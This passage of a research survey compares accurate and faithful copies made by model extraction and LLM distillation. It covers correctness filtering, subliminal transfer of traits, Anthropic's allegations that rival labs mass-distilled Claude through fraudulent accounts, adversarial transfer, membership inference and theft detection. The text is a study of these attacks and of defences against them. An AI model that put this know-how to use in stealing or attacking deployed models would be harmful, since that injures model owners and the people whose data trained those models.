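| Problem | Student's answer | Teacher's answer | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many more blocks are in a tower than in a house? | 24 | 20 | 0.77 |
| How many pieces of gum are in 28 packages of 4? | 56 | 112 | 0.79 |
| Of 310 students, 185 chose potatoes. How many chose bacon? | 125 | 125 | 0.13 |

On the two answers with high scores, the student was wrong and the teacher was right. In the last example, both models subtract 185 from 310. The only difference is that the teacher first writes the problem as an equation, but Ramesh and colleagues describe the two models' steps as entirely different.

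In the first example, the student subtracts the 13 blocks in the house from all 37 blocks the child owns, instead of from the 33 in the tower. This could be a slip with one number or a misreading of the question. The BLEU score doesn't show which, although only a misreading would mean the student had reasoned differently.

The researchers checked BLEU against a second measure, which compares numerical representations of the texts' meanings, and found a correlation of 0.97. But both measures compare whole texts, so they can share a weakness. A more direct test would compare the intermediate results in order, or change a number in the problem and check whether both models' answers change in the same way.

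### From copying style to copying ability

People can also mistake similar style for similar ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the copies' answers, but the copies had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its ability, and they improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

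Later developers trained student models on worked solutions as well as answers. *TraceForge* (2026) cites Orca, a model that learned from larger models' explanations, and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained smaller models on selected solutions to pass on its reasoning ability. According to *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), training on a stronger model's reasoning is now a dominant way to make small models better at mathematics. So the 2023 result no longer describes what imitation can achieve on problems with checkable answers.

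A student can become more accurate by learning from these solutions even when the reasoning in them isn't the teacher's own. *TraceForge* keeps the answer from a strong teacher but generates new reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. An earlier method, Trace Inversion, produced artificial reasoning that sometimes trained students better than the original reasoning did, though its results on programming were weaker.

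*Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites experiments by Lee and colleagues in which student models learned from explanations written to justify an answer already given. These explanations could make distillation less effective even when the answer was correct.

### Keeping only the right answers

An attacker can ask the victim the same question several times and choose which solutions to train on. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes the general process of reasoning distillation as collecting $K$ solutions to each problem, filtering or processing them, and training the student on the result. A correctness filter keeps only solutions whose final answer is right.

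Suppose the victim answers a question correctly with probability $a$. A flexible substitute trained on all the victim's answers would learn to be right with probability $a$ as well. With a filter, the substitute sees only right answers, provided that at least one of the $K$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-a)^K$$

If the victim answers a question correctly 20% of the time and the attacker collects 16 solutions, the chance that at least one is correct is 97%. The substitute can then learn the right answer to a question the victim usually gets wrong. If the victim never gets it right, the filter discards every solution, and the substitute learns neither the victim's mistake nor the right answer.

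Filtering out the victim's wrong answers favours accuracy. It is another way of using true labels, because the attacker needs to know the right answers or be able to check them, for example by running a program. An attacker who wants fidelity should keep the wrong answers too, since they show where the victim fails.

Filtering for correct answers can discard much of the data. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) collected solutions to 1,800 economic problems from its teacher, QwQ-32B, and kept only the 868 with the right answer. The other 932 would have been the most useful to someone studying the teacher's weaknesses.

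Researchers could measure how much filtering lowers fidelity by training one student on filtered solutions and another on unfiltered ones, then counting how many of the teacher's mistakes each repeats. Both students would need the same number of solutions to the same questions. Otherwise, the filtered student would have less data and a larger share of easy questions, and either difference could also affect its accuracy.

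A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a good solution. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes a programming exercise whose checker ran only the program, so a correct program passed even when unrelated text followed it. In a mathematics example, the teacher correctly found that someone could paint a fifth of a wall in nine minutes and then began to discuss spelling. A student trained on such solutions may copy the teacher's digressions along with its right answers.

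Training on wrong answers makes a copy more faithful only if the student learns them as if they were right. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* describes methods that instead pair a wrong solution with a correction, so that the student learns to avoid the mistake.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can acquire some of a teacher's traits from text that contains no mistakes. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning and found it when student and teacher started from the same pretrained model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything but numbers, fine-tuned a student on the rest, and asked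 the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes acquired the teacher's preference. This is fidelity on a question that has no true answer and never appeared in the training data. A correctness filter can't prevent it, because the numbers contain no errors. Nief and colleagues cite Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who found that the signal was in the tokens where student and teacher would have made different predictions. When they left those tokens out of training, the effect disappeared.

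The shared base model may explain why this works, even though starting an image classifier from its teacher's initial weights did not make it more faithful. In Nief and colleagues' experiment, the teacher is the base model with an extra instruction, so the student starts with exactly the teacher's weights and only has to learn the effect of that instruction.

But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex that addition can be. Before training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, the share was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32, and only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

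The surrounding text mattered even more. In one test, the instructions during training identified the student as ChatGPT. At rank 8, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same instructions, but in only 0.9% when the instructions identified it as Qwen.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on traits. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies there. A substitute is most likely to pick up unintended traits if its maker starts from the same open model as the victim's developer. Someone who copies a rival's closed model usually has to start from a different one.

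### What AI companies say about large-scale copying

In 2026, several AI companies said that others were distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of distillation and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

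These are Anthropic's allegations about its competitors. They rest largely on its own account records, and it uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. But if its description is right, the labs wanted accuracy (or ability more generally) and had little interest in fidelity.

The alleged queries targeted valuable skills, such as programming, tool use and reasoning, whereas someone looking for Claude's weaknesses would also want to know where it fails. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A thief who wants a capable model benefits from switching to a better teacher, but someone trying to reproduce the old model would have to keep querying it.

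The alleged treatment of the answers also suggests that the labs wanted capable models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic says that Zhipu "cleaned" Claude's reasoning before training its own models on it. In a letter to a US congressional committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI similarly said that Chinese companies had begun to combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences. Cleaning can make a student more accurate, but it may also remove the mistakes and habits that a faithful copy would need.

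Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek wanted its models to handle those topics differently from Claude.

Two of the allegations could be read as attempts at fidelity. Anthropic says that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to train its Qwen models. This training copies the victim's steps, but the experiments on artificial reasoning show that copied steps can help even when accuracy is the only goal. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well. A student trained this way doesn't imitate Claude's answers, but it may learn to give answers that Claude would score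 highly, even where Claude's grading is mistaken.

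## What difference does it make which kind of copy someone has?

If Anthropic's account is right, the labs that copied Claude wanted its abilities and had little use for its mistakes. Shared mistakes matter more to someone who plans to attack the victim, and to an owner trying to prove that a rival's model is stolen. A fidelity score is a poor measure of how many of the victim's mistakes a copy repeats.

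Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained 180 substitutes for each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, using only the victims' top labels. The table shows four substitutes trained on 45,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images. "Pretrained" networks were first trained on ImageNet.

| Victim (accuracy) | Substitute (accuracy) | Fidelity | Right answers repeated | Mistakes repeated |
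|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (91.8%) | Small network (90.3%) | 90.6% | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| Small network (91.8%) | Large, pretrained (96.3%) | 92.0% | 98.5% | 19.4% |
| Large network (93.6%) | Large, pretrained (96.7%) | 93.5% | 98.4% | 21.1% |
| Large, pretrained (97.1%) | Large, pretrained (96.5%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 51.4% |

*The last two figures in the second row are calculated from the published scores.*

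The first two substitutes had the same victim, which got 824 of the 10,000 test images wrong. The small substitute repeated 359 of those errors, and the pretrained one repeated only 160. The pretrained one still had higher fidelity because it repeated more of the victim's right answers. Someone looking for the victim's weaknesses would therefore learn more from the small substitute, despite its lower fidelity.

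### Attacks on the victim

The simplest attack reuses one of the copy's mistakes unchanged. For example, a spammer finds a spam message that the copy lets through and sends it, hoping that the real filter makes the same mistake. The attack's success depends on how often the victim shares the copy's mistakes. The small substitute made 973 mistakes, and the victim shared 37% of them. The pretrained one made 371, and the victim shared 43%. So the more accurate copy gives an attacker fewer mistakes to exploit, but each one is slightly more likely to work on the victim.

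Whether an adversarial example made on a copy also works on the victim depends on where the two models' boundaries lie. In the earlier threshold example, the truth changes from "low" to "high" at 0 and the victim's answer changes at 0.1. Suppose an attacker wants the victim to label an input at −0.05 "high". On a perfectly accurate copy, moving the input to 0.01 is enough, but the victim still labels it "low". A faithful copy would show that the input has to pass 0.1. An attacker who can move the input by 0.2 succeeds with either copy, so the copy's closeness to the victim should matter most when the changes have to be small.

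Jagielski and colleagues tested transfer with near-exact copies (99.31% to 100% fidelity) of digit-reading networks. They made adversarial examples on the copies by changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range. The examples fooled the victims 100% of the time, even when they came from the least faithful copies. The result fits the theory, but the experiment had no low-fidelity copy for comparison, and adversarial examples often fool unrelated models too.

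*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) compares copies made by different extraction attacks and concludes that those made by its own attack are more useful for later attacks. Its explanation is that a high-fidelity copy should have a decision boundary similar to the victim's. But a better extraction attack usually makes a copy both more accurate and more faithful, so this comparison can't show which of the two makes the copy more useful.

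To separate the effects of accuracy and fidelity, researchers would need copies of one victim with equal accuracy but different fidelity. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. One obstacle is that many studies of adversarial examples measure only transfer, not the copy's accuracy or fidelity, as Oliynyk and colleagues note in their review of 47 papers.

Suitable copies exist. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports a pretrained copy of the small network that was 89.3% accurate and 87.4% faithful after 5,000 queries. The small copy in the table's first row was 0.9 points more accurate and 3.2 points more faithful. The paper doesn't report transfer for either copy. The two also have different architectures, which alone could affect transfer, so a careful test would use several pairs.

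### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference relies on a model behaving differently on records it was trained on, often by being more confident about them. A victim's 99% confidence suggests that a record was in its training data only if a similar model trained without that record would be less confident. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) therefore uses shadow models, which the attacker trains to behave like the victim. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, and can compare its outputs on those records with its outputs on others.

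Suppose the victim is 99% confident on a record, while shadow models that never saw the record average 80%. The gap could mean that the record was in the victim's training data, or only that the victim is more confident about everything. Shadow models that match the victim's usual confidence rule out the second explanation.

*GLiRA* (2024) trains its shadow models by distillation from the victim. It outperformed earlier attacks in most of the image-classification settings tested, especially when the attacker knew little about the victim. According to *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025), attacks that train shadow models without reference to the victim typically need hundreds of them to perform well. These findings are better evidence that imitation helps than the transfer results are, but distillation can also change a shadow model's accuracy, so they don't isolate the effect of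 fidelity.

A perfect copy would be useless as a shadow model because it would give the suspicious record 99% confidence, just as the victim does, and leave the attacker with nothing to compare. The ideal shadow model matches the victim except for the effect of that one record. Label agreement barely measures this, because two models can agree on every label and still differ widely in confidence.

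### Shared mistakes as evidence of theft

An owner who suspects a rival of theft can send the rival's model some test inputs and compare its answers with the victim's. How much each answer counts depends on its likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{the suspect is a copy})}{\Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{the suspect is unrelated})}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the answer is about equally likely either way and so tells the owner almost nothing. In the first row of the table above, the copy repeated about 95% of the victim's right answers and 44% of its mistakes. Assume, purely for illustration, that an unrelated model would repeat 94% and 20%. The owner tries 20 inputs that the victim gets right and 20 that it gets wrong:

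| Victim's answers | Suspect matches | Ratio for each match | Ratio for each mismatch | All 20 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 19 of 20 | 0.95 / 0.94 = 1.01 | 0.05 / 0.06 = 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Wrong | 9 of 20 | 0.44 / 0.20 = 2.2 | 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.7 | 24 |

The suspect matched far more of the right answers, but they leave the odds of copying almost unchanged. The nine shared mistakes, even after allowing for the eleven that differ, multiply the odds by 24. (Multiplying the ratios assumes that the answers are independent. Similar images tend to cause similar mistakes, so the true figure would probably be lower.)

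The result depends heavily on the assumed 20%. If unrelated models repeated 40% of the victim's mistakes, each match would have a ratio of only 1.1. *Are You Stealing My Model?* (2022) deals with this by choosing inputs that the victim gets wrong and unrelated models get right.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, studied a very simple test of this kind. The owner picks an input that the victim misclassifies and flags the suspect if it gives the same wrong answer. An exact copy always fails the test. For any other model, in the notation used earlier, the chance that one such question clears it is at least

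$$\frac{A_S - F}{1 - A_V}$$

Here $A_S$ is the suspect's accuracy, $A_V$ is the victim's, and $F$ is how often they agree. If the victim is right 90% of the time, the suspect is right 92% of the time, and they agree on 88% of inputs, one question clears the suspect at least 40% of the time. If they agree more often than the suspect is right, the formula gives no guarantee, and the owner has to use unrelated models to find out how many shared mistakes are normal.

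Godinot and colleagues compared the test with randomly chosen inputs, allowing 100 queries and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

| Kind of copy | Caught with the victim's mistakes | Caught with random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked model, unchanged | 100% | 100% |
| Leaked model with some weights removed | 91% | 71% |
| Trained on the victim's probabilities | 78% | 46% |
| Trained on the victim's labels | 46% | 7% |

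Testing with random inputs detected 7% of the copies trained on labels, which is close to the false-alarm rate and so hardly better than guessing. Testing with inputs the victim gets wrong worked much better but still missed over half of these copies.

A flag isn't proof of copying either. With a 78% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, a flag multiplies the odds that a suspect is a copy by about 16. If one suspect in 100 is a copy, a flagged suspect still has an 86% chance of being innocent. The real error rates may be worse, because Godinot and colleagues found that the collections of models used for such tests make stolen and innocent models too easy to tell apart.

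Some evidence of theft doesn't depend on a model's mistakes. Dataset inference tests whether a suspect model's knowledge came from the owner's private training data. But according to *Holmes* (2025), it easily flags innocent models as stolen if their training data resemble the victim's. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) reports a similar problem with non-linear models, however much private data the owner reveals, and finds that the method also misses some stolen models.

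A copy trained for accuracy may share fewer of the original model's mistakes, and shared mistakes are evidence of copying. An owner who finds few shared mistakes therefore can't conclude that the suspect model wasn't copied from theirs.

### Changing the probabilities but not the label

Owners can also try to make the victim's answers less useful for training a copy. Many customers read only the top label, so a service can keep that label and distort the probabilities without affecting those customers. Anyone who trains a copy on the full probabilities will be training it on distorted data.

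Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, adapted a defence of this kind from language models to classifiers. The owner keeps a small model as a stand-in for the thief's substitute. The defence tries to reduce the substitute's fidelity directly. For each query, it estimates which classes would train the stand-in to disagree with the victim if given more probability, and it raises those probabilities.

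To protect the top label, the defence limits the strength of the change for each input:

$$\lambda(x) = \min_j \frac{g_j - m}{c_j}$$

The gap $g_j$ is the difference between the log-probabilities of the top class and class $j$. The rate $c_j$ is how quickly the change closes that gap, and the minimum covers only classes whose gap is shrinking. The reserve $m$, which Ullah and Khojasteh set at 0.05, keeps the top class ahead. The owner also sets a maximum strength, and an input whose gap is already below the reserve gets no change.

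Suppose a two-class victim is 88% sure of its answer, which is a gap of 2, and the change closes the gap at a rate of 8. The largest safe strength is then (2 − 0.05) / 8, or about 0.24, at which the service reports 51% and 49%. The label stays the same, but a customer who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would now send this one too.

The authors trained substitutes with and without the defence, and also trained some on the top labels alone.

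| Data set | Undefended probabilities | Defended probabilities | Top labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3 / 49 | 30.0 / 31 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4 / 83 | 51.8 / 52 | 81.6 |

*The middle columns give task accuracy / agreement with the victim, in percent. The last column gives accuracy.*

Ullah and Khojasteh describe the defended copy as both a worse model and a worse copy. On CIFAR-10, the second largely follows from the first. The victim was 92.7% accurate, so by the earlier bounds it agreed with the undefended copy on at least 74% of images and with the defended copy on at most 59%. Agreement therefore had to fall by at least 15 points, regardless of how many of the victim's mistakes each copy reproduced.

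Fidelity and accuracy can't differ by more than the victim's error rate, so if the victim is accurate, a defence can't greatly lower one score without lowering the other. It could still change how many of the victim's mistakes a copy repeats. On CIFAR-10, agreement exceeded accuracy by about 1.6 points without the defence and 0.2 with it, so the balance may have shifted from copied errors towards corrected ones. But Ullah and Khojasteh rounded agreement to whole percentages, which could explain much of that change.

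The defence's main limit, shown in the last column of the table, is that it leaves the top labels unchanged, so a substitute trained only on them is as accurate as before. These victims' predictions were so confident that even their undistorted probabilities had offered almost no advantage over labels.

Distorted probabilities hinder equation-solving attacks more, because they produce false equations. Jagielski and colleagues say that their weight-recovery attack fails if the service alters or withholds its probabilities. Such a defence does affect the two goals differently, because it blocks that route to a near-perfect copy but a thief can still train an accurate one on the labels. For very small networks, the label-only attacks described earlier may still recover the parameters.

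Ullah and Khojasteh also tried a version that lifts the limit for one input in ten, so that the service sometimes returns a false label. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the victim's accuracy by 6.4 points and the label-only substitute's from 47.0% to 38.5%. The service gave the same false label every time, and substitutes learned it. Such a substitute is faithful to what the service returns but not to the model behind it, so anyone reporting a fidelity score would have to specify which of the two it refers to. An owner might also use the false labels as evidence of theft, since an unrelated model would be unlikely to repeat them.

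### What the owner loses

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* questions the usual assumption that a thief with a high-fidelity copy has gained much of the victim's commercial value, because equally faithful copies can give different answers about the same person. The paper adds that a copy may shift errors from one demographic group to another. A lender that replaced its credit model with such a copy might reject different applicants and have trouble explaining why.

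That objection matters most to buyers who need the victim's exact decisions. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a simpler kind of loss, in which the thief opens a cheaper rival service and takes the owner's customers. A copy used this way only has to be good at the task. The pretrained copy of the small network repeated fewer than a fifth of its victim's mistakes, but it was 4.5 points more accurate, so customers who wanted correct labels would have good reason to prefer it.

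The difference between an accurate copy and a faithful one is smaller when the victim is accurate. Any copy accurate enough to compete with such a victim will also have a high fidelity score, but so would an independently built competitor.

Accuracy can also overstate what the thief gained from the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues trained the same kind of pretrained network, a ResNet-18, on labels from each of their three victims:

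| Images sent to the victim | Victim 91.8% accurate | Victim 93.6% accurate | Victim 97.1% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.4% |
| Similar images from another collection | 87.6% | 89.4% | 91.4% |

*Each cell gives the substitute's accuracy.*

When the thief used the CIFAR-10 training images, the choice of victim to label them made almost no difference. The thief succeeded mainly because it had the right images and a good pretrained network, and any source of reasonably correct labels would probably have worked. With other images, a better victim produced a better copy.

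A fairer measure of the thief's gain is how much better the copy is than a model the thief could have built without the victim. Jagielski and colleagues used this standard when they attacked the classifier trained on Instagram images. The owner's loss depends on how many customers leave, so it can be larger or smaller than the thief's gain, but none of these experiments measured sales.

According to a review by Oliynyk and colleagues, current law protects machine-learning models as trade secrets, and an owner whose model leaks can no longer protect it by legal means. If so, publishing a victim model's exact parameters could seriously harm its owner even if nobody used the copy to compete.
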